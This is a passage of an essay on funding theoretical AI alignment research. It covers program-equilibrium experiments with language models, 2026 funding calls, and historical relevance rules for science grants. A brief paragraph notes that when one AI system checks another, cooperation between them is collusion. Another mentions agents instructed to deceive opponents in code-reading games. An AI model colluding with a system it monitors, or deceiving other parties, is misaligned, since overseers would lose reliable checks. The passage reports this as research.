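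The model in Glass's game had instructions to apply each document, but a deployed agent might not follow the strategy it publishes. The applicant would have to test whether the agent follows it, or have the agent delegate the decision to a short program that the agent can't override.

The next step is to measure how often agents misread each other. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings.

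To see whether that is good enough, suppose two conditional cooperators each read the other correctly 88% of the time and otherwise defect by mistake. With the payoffs above, each averages about 2.87. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets 5 in the 12% of games where the other player misreads it and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.48, so cooperation would still be the better choice at this rate of honest error. But a defector whose disguised code fooled the other player 47% of the time would do as well as a cooperator, so the tests should include programs designed to deceive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner began testing this by telling some agents to use deception, and found that these agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

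The experiment would also need a comparison group that can't read code. In the same study, language models wrote programs for ten rounds and could inspect the opponent's previous program each time. Their programs relied most on the opponent's code in the first round and much less afterwards, when they mainly responded to the history of play. The cooperation may therefore have resulted more from repetition than from program equilibrium. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund this study, which had only two players, simple games and perfect transparency.

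Larger populations can cause problems for the theory itself. Some programs simulate the opponent instead of looking for a proof, and cooperate without simulating in a small share of cases so that the chain of simulations eventually ends. If that share is 5%, the average chain is 20 programs long. With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the expected number of simulations grows by a factor of 1.9 at every level and the process may never finish. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) gives this as a reason the method works poorly with more than two players.

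Real agents will also know less about each other than FairBot does, perhaps only that they come from the same company. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to cover partial knowledge. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, greater transparency led to more cooperation. They point out that this could be bad for safety. If developers use one AI system to check another, cooperation between the two is collusion. An applicant would therefore have to measure the effects on third parties as well as on the players.

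A separate gap lies between programs that people write and networks that gradient descent trains. In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) replace each program with an adjustable number that affects both players' chances of cooperating. Suppose both players start by cooperating half the time. With the payoffs above, a rise of one percentage point in a player's own chance lowers that player's payoff by 0.015 points, while the same rise in the other player's chance raises it by 0.035. Selfish training therefore moves towards cooperation if changing a player's number affects the other's behaviour more than three-sevenths as strongly as the player's own. However, training did not reliably find cooperation when it also had to learn how strongly the players respond to each other, starting from no response. Todorov and colleagues name partial transparency, larger populations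 and longer interactions as the next steps towards realism.

This is a lot to add to a theory proposal, though the call required only a credible method in the application, not results. But the method needs realistic test environments, which the funders considered scarce and offered to pay other applicants to build. They encouraged theorists to team up with those applicants. Such a partnership would suit a theorist with a finished theorem much better than one still looking for the right definition.

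### Schmidt Sciences' call on trustworthy AI

Schmidt Sciences ran a separate call in 2026 on the science of trustworthy AI. It offered funding for one to three years in two tiers, one of up to \$1 million and the other from \$1 million to more than \$5 million, and was most interested in ambitious projects in the larger tier. The programme supports technical research that helps people understand, predict and control risks from frontier AI systems, so a theorist still had to connect their work to those systems.

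But Schmidt Sciences' call, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, does not exclude toy systems or theory. Its list of excluded topics mostly covers areas such as policy, product engineering and projects exclusively about interpretability, which had their own programme. The agenda invites simplified settings in which misaligned behaviour reliably appears, so that researchers can measure it and compare methods.

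The Schmidt Sciences call also includes questions for theorists. One is which theoretical predictions about inductive biases hold in practice and where they fail, which would suit singular learning theory. Others are what it means for an AI system to be misaligned, and when the idea of a "goal" helps to predict a system's behaviour. These are deconfusion questions, although they are about trained systems. Schmidt Sciences was less keen on new theory about overseeing AI systems that outperform people. It said most work on this had been theoretical and it wanted experiments, so a new theorem about debate would have fitted AISI's fund better.

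An applicant could have submitted the program equilibrium proposal here without a method for extending it to whole populations, because the agenda mentions commitment devices for AI systems. Reviewers might still have rejected it as too far from frontier systems. With the joint call's exclusion, the applicant would at least have known this before writing the proposal.

### Where theorists could apply in late 2026

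Both calls closed before the autumn. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders' public information last updated on 1 November, found no announced awards from either, so outsiders couldn't yet see how strictly reviewers had applied the rules. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had open calls for training, events and new organizations, but none for theory. The bulletin lists several other possibilities:

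| Funder | What it supports | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| ILIAD | Projects that raise the scientific standard of foundational alignment research | Rolling applications, no published grant sizes |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | Research on corrigibility | At least \$200,000 in 2026, with a second-round deadline of 31 October |
| Lightcone Commons | Proposals that its evaluators recommend to a group of donors | Rolling applications, with about \$45 million expected from the first round |
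| Transformative AI Fund | Early-stage work, mainly in technical safety and governance | Rolling applications, typically \$10,000 to \$150,000 |
| Manifund | Public proposals that donors can choose to fund | Up to \$500,000 |

Only ILIAD, which also runs conferences on theoretical alignment, explicitly asked for foundational work, and it accepted individuals who were not at universities. The Corrigibility Research Fund is open to theory because of its subject, but it is small. Its first round gave \$132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of \$16,500 each. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. The bulletin mentions no machine learning condition for any of the five, though evaluators could still ask about relevance.

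Lightcone Commons had the most money and unusually well-informed evaluators. They include Soares, Yudkowsky, Ngo and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, so they could understand an agent foundations proposal. In 2025 Open Philanthropy had doubted that it could provide such evaluators. But reviewers who understand a field may still decline to fund it, and Soares and Yudkowsky's institute had concluded by 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time.

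## Relevance rules in public science funding

The 2026 calls are too recent to show how a relevance requirement changes what research people propose and carry out. Governments have used similar rules for much longer. In 1969 the US Congress made military relevance a condition of defence research funding, and from 2009 to 2020 applicants to Britain's research councils had to explain who outside universities would benefit from their work. Economists have also traced publicly funded research to later patents, which gives a rough idea of how well stated relevance predicts use.

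### The Mansfield Amendment

One sentence in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-121* (1969), a military spending act, barred the Department of Defense from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The rule is usually called the Mansfield Amendment after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, who complained that the department had spent \$400 million in a year on research unrelated to its mission. Physics Today reported the department's reply that \$400 million was its total for fairly basic research, much of which served current or potential military needs.

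The amendment made relevance an eligibility criterion, and it applied to existing projects as well as new ones. For each project, a manager had to write a statement explaining its purpose and its military use. But the department never defined "direct and apparent", and one official told auditors that it shouldn't set specific criteria. The auditors worked for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which checks government spending for Congress. GAO's *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship Of Research* gives the results:

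| Agency | Basic research projects reviewed | Disqualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4% |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 9% |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8% |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | 403 | 0 | 0% |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% |

ARPA asked only that each project have at least one military application, and found that every project had one. Its director said the agency had pushed its projects towards defence two years earlier.

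The disqualified projects accounted for \$8.8 million, or about 2%, of that year's \$379 million for basic research, and the services cancelled only \$2.2 million of planned spending. The long-term loss was larger, because many of these projects had been funded for ten years or more and would probably have kept their funding. Even so, The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) was close when it predicted that the rule could end most defence grants at Harvard but probably wouldn't. The budget was shrinking regardless of the rule, and an Air Force official explained in Physics Today that the cuts were far larger than the value of the questionable projects, so the service mainly used the rule to decide what to cut.

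Whether a project was rejected depended heavily on who reviewed it. In the Navy's general physics programme, the scientific officers closest to the work rejected 5 of 200 projects, and their superiors raised the total to 47. In the Air Force's astronomy programme, reviewers rejected 88 projects, and a senior official then reinstated 73 of them. He said the reviewers came from other fields and didn't seem to know how astronomy could help with communications and surveillance.

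The chief of naval research explained similar disagreements in his own service differently, saying that people directly involved in a project are more enthusiastic about it. Both explanations are plausible, so anyone funding agent foundations has to consider that outsiders may miss a proposal's relevance and that insiders may be too keen to find it.

The rule affected theoretical research unevenly. The Army disqualified 17 of about 120 mathematics projects, a much higher rate than for its research as a whole. One was about Riemann surfaces, which let mathematicians treat an expression with several values as if it had only one. The Army had paid for this work for 16 years because experts rated it highly, although its laboratories had said that it had no direct application to their needs. But the Air Force removed only 10 of more than 200 mathematics projects in its first round of reviews,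 a lower rate than for its other research. It eventually dropped 26 of 27 nuclear physics projects.

Some of the rejected work was useful. The Air Force stopped paying for research on a better rabies vaccine because rabies wasn't a specifically military problem and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) already funded work on it. The Navy dropped a 15-year project that used radio signals to locate objects in the sky, partly because it saw no direct relationship to naval needs. The US Naval Observatory now uses measurements of this kind to track the Earth's rotation, and satellite navigation depends on that tracking. The Navy case shows how easily reviewers can miss an indirect use, though one case can't establish that the rule did more harm than good.

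Scientists who lost military funding could apply elsewhere. GAO noted that the National Science Foundation had requested a larger budget, partly to support good projects that the military no longer funded. A theorist whose work fails an alignment funder's relevance requirement has far fewer alternatives.

The amendment changed how officials described research more than the research itself. The Army office that funded university work found that nearly every project needed a clearer relevance statement, but it rejected only 78 of 487, and headquarters reinstated 14 of those. The Navy had a category for projects whose titles or stated aims broke the rule but could be reworded to comply. Officials told GAO that the proper phrases could make nearly any project relevant. ARPA's \$9.6 million plan for computer tools for behavioural scientists came with a statement that the tools might show why a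 few fighter pilots become aces, or help plan an airdrop of safe-conduct passes.

The strict wording lasted less than eleven months. The U.S. Congress replaced it in *Public Law 91-441* (1970) with a weaker test, under which research needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. GAO's figures cover projects that already had funding, so they can't show how many scientists stopped applying or chose a different subject because of the amendment. That effect may have been larger than the one the auditors counted.

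### Pathways to Impact

Britain's research councils asked for much less than a direct relationship. From 2009, applicants attached a two-page plan, called Pathways to Impact, for bringing about change outside academia, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*. They also wrote a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who outside universities would benefit and how. The councils said they still judged proposals mainly on the quality of the research, and anyone who saw no route to impact could use the space to explain why. But Chubb (2017) points out in *Instrumentalism and epistemic responsibility* that a good statement could still tip the balance between two proposals.

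Twenty prominent scientists, with Donald Braben as their main spokesman, urged the government to abandon the idea. They argued that the greatest discoveries came from creativity and luck, and that Michael Faraday wouldn't have discovered electromagnetic induction under such a rule. This seems overstated, since Faraday could have used his two pages to say that he had no application in mind. Braben also predicted that the requirement would make academics lie in their applications, which researchers could investigate.

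*Artifice or integrity in the marketization of research impact* (Chubb and Watermeyer, 2016) drew on interviews with 50 academics in Britain and Australia, where applicants faced a similar demand. Many talked openly about exaggeration. A British chemistry professor said, "If I want to do basic science I have to tell you lies." Others thought they were only presenting their work in the best light, or said that anyone who refused to go along with this would get into trouble with their department. The temptation to exaggerate was strongest in pure mathematics, philosophy and other subjects far from practical use.

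According to Chubb's thesis, the sample consisted of 51 interviews, 30 at one British university and 21 at one Australian university, both research-intensive. She conducted them between 2011 and 2015, mostly with people who had recently applied for grants. The universities' research offices supplied the names, and five of the British interviewees took part as a condition of an award for increasing the impact of their work. Chubb wanted a rich range of views, not a representative sample. Some interviewees were also describing what they believed other people did. The study is therefore good evidence that academics exaggerate and of why, but it can't show how common this is.

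Times Higher Education reported that academics "routinely lie and exaggerate" about impact. In *Impact sensationalism* (2016), Chubb and Watermeyer objected to sensational headlines about their findings. They also reported a rebuttal from Aidan Byrne, a former head of the Australian Research Council, who said that a few proposals went too far but most were accurate, and that expert reviewers could tell the difference. Some interviewees who had reviewed proposals were less confident. A British physicist said he couldn't be sure whether applicants' claims were true.

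Part of the trouble was that interviewees often thought the councils wanted a prediction of what would happen, when the official guidance asked only about potential benefits. Several replied that explaining who will benefit and how is much the same as predicting. A theorist who has to write a theory of change for an alignment funder could easily make the same assumption and claim more certainty than the funder wants. A funder could prevent some of this by asking for claims that reviewers can check, such as which assumptions a trained network would have to satisfy, or by helping people write the explanation, as AISI's research sponsors did.

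UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that now includes the research councils, dropped Pathways to Impact statements in March 2020. In its notice, *Pathways to Impact*, UKRI said that the statements had helped to change the culture, so a separate section was no longer necessary, and that removing it would reduce bureaucracy. Another of UKRI's reasons, according to the University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals*, was that the statements had been of little benefit in funding decisions. The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* said that applicants often left them until the end and believed they hardly counted. Fenby-Hulse doubted that they had produced any significant impact that wouldn't have happened anyway.

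These explanations are compatible. If nearly every applicant can write two plausible pages, the pages won't help anyone choose between proposals, even if all applicants are sincere. Such a test mainly wastes time. It becomes biased only if reviewers take it seriously and honest theorists admit they see no application while others invent one.

The University of Cambridge (2020) told its researchers that impact was still one of UKRI's assessment criteria and that they should discuss it in the main case for their project. Research Professional News reported that UKRI began consulting in January 2022 on how applicants should address impact.

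### Does stated relevance predict use?

Neither rule came with a check on whether projects that sounded relevant turned out to be more useful. The best evidence on this comes from medicine. *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) examined links between patents and 365,380 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2007. About 8% of the grants led directly to a patent, usually one owned by a university or hospital, while 31% produced a paper that a private-sector patent later cited. A funder that looked only at its grantees' own patents would therefore have missed most of the links.

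To compare applied and basic research, Li and her co-authors used software to check whether each grant's abstract matched a standard medical term for a disease. About half did. Patents cited research from 35% of these disease-oriented grants and from 30% of the others. The citation rate was almost the same for research on patients as for other research, and for projects that NIH had requested on a particular topic as for projects that scientists had proposed themselves.

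Stated relevance predicted use, but only slightly. Suppose NIH makes 100 disease-oriented grants and 100 other grants, and 35 of the first group and 30 of the second will have a link to a patent. If NIH funds only the disease-oriented grants, it loses the other 30. If it then spends the savings on 100 more disease-oriented grants with the same success rate, it gets 35 in their place, a net gain of five. But those extra grants would go to proposals that NIH had previously turned down, so even this gain of five is optimistic.

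The comparison has three limits. An applicant who mentioned a disease just to please reviewers would count as disease-oriented, which could make a real difference between the two kinds of research look smaller. All the grants had passed NIH's review, so the figures don't cover basic research that NIH rejected. A patent may also cite a paper for legal reasons even if the inventors didn't use it.

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones (2017) followed longer chains of citations, using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. An article is one step away from a patent that cites it directly, and two steps away if the patent instead cites another article that cites it. According to Kellogg Insight, 80% of papers with at least one citation were connected to a later patent in this way, which was more than Jones had expected. Most of the connected papers were two to four steps away.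 Computer science tended to be close to patents and mathematics far from them.

The 80% figure is easy to over-interpret. If 20 later articles cite each article, a chain of four steps can reach 160,000 articles, and only one of them needs a link to a patent to make a connection. A connection also doesn't show that anyone relied on the original result, since later articles may cite it for its concept or vocabulary, or as an example of a different approach. By the same method, Soares and colleagues' 2015 paper on corrigibility would count as connected to the language-model experiments of 2026, which didn't use its equations.

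A later study by Watzinger, Krieger and Schnitzer found that patents closer to science were more novel and more likely to be either very valuable or nearly worthless. This qualifies the comparison of NIH grants, because two kinds of research can lead to patents equally often and still differ in how much their best patents are worth. A funder looking for a rare but very large success might sensibly prefer the riskier kind, while one that has to show steady results would not.

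### When use has to come before a deadline

The patent studies count any use as a success. That standard fits NIH, which has done its job if research on worms leads to a cancer drug, even though nobody planned it. Alignment funders have the narrower goal of making AI systems safer. A theorem about ideal agents might help economists or software engineers without doing that, so the share of basic research that eventually proves useful to somebody overstates how often theoretical work would meet these funders' goal.

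The more important difference is that public funders can support thousands of projects and wait decades for some of them to prove useful, while an alignment result needs to be ready before developers build the systems it is meant to make safe. Theory usually takes longer to apply. In Ahmadpoor and Jones's data, the average delay between an article and a patent that cited it directly was about 6.7 years, rising to nearly 20 years for articles several citation steps from a patent.

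To see how much this matters, suppose an applied project and a theoretical one are equally likely to prove useful eventually. Suppose also that, as long as nobody has used the work, the chance that someone will start doing so is the same every year. With average waits of 6.7 and 20 years, the chance that a useful result comes into use before the deadline is:

| Years until the deadline | Applied project | Theoretical project |
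|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53% | 22% |
| 10 | 78% | 39% |
| 30 | 99% | 78% |

The theory is worth about four-fifths as much as the applied work if the deadline is 30 years away, but only about two-fifths as much if it is five years away. A funder facing the shorter deadline should require a higher chance of success, a larger benefit or some other advantage from theory, even if its reviewers are fair. Nobody knows the deadline, but if 5, 10 and 30 years are equally likely, the chances average 77% for the applied project and 46% for the theoretical one.

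The penalty also grows as the deadline approaches. Open Philanthropy's advisers judged MIRI's work in 2016 partly by whether it would help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. If a useful theory takes 20 years on average to come into use, one published in 2016 had a 63% chance of being used by 2036, while one published in 2026 has a 39% chance. Someone who supported a proposal in 2016 could therefore reasonably reject an equally good one now.

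Patents may be a poor guide to how long alignment theory takes to become useful. The field is small and its researchers read each other's work, so useful results don't depend on strangers finding them. Other researchers extended the 2025 world-model theorem to partly hidden environments in less than a year, although nine years passed between the 2015 corrigibility paper and Thornley's training experiments. AI systems that prove theorems quickly may also shorten the delay, but less so when researchers don't know which question to ask.

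A theory that comes too late for the first in a series of increasingly capable systems might still help with later ones, provided the early systems don't cause a catastrophe. Much of the case for slow research depends on that possibility. If an early failure would be irreversible, a theory completed afterwards has no value for alignment, even if it might otherwise have led to many patents.

Requiring proposals to mention machine learning is a poor way to select research that will be useful in time, because an experiment on current models can take too long to matter, while a theorem about idealized agents can be ready in a few months. A funder worried about time should ask who would use the result, what they would have to do before they could use it, and how long each step would take. Applicants can exaggerate those answers too, but a reviewer can check the first few steps against what has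 happened a year later.
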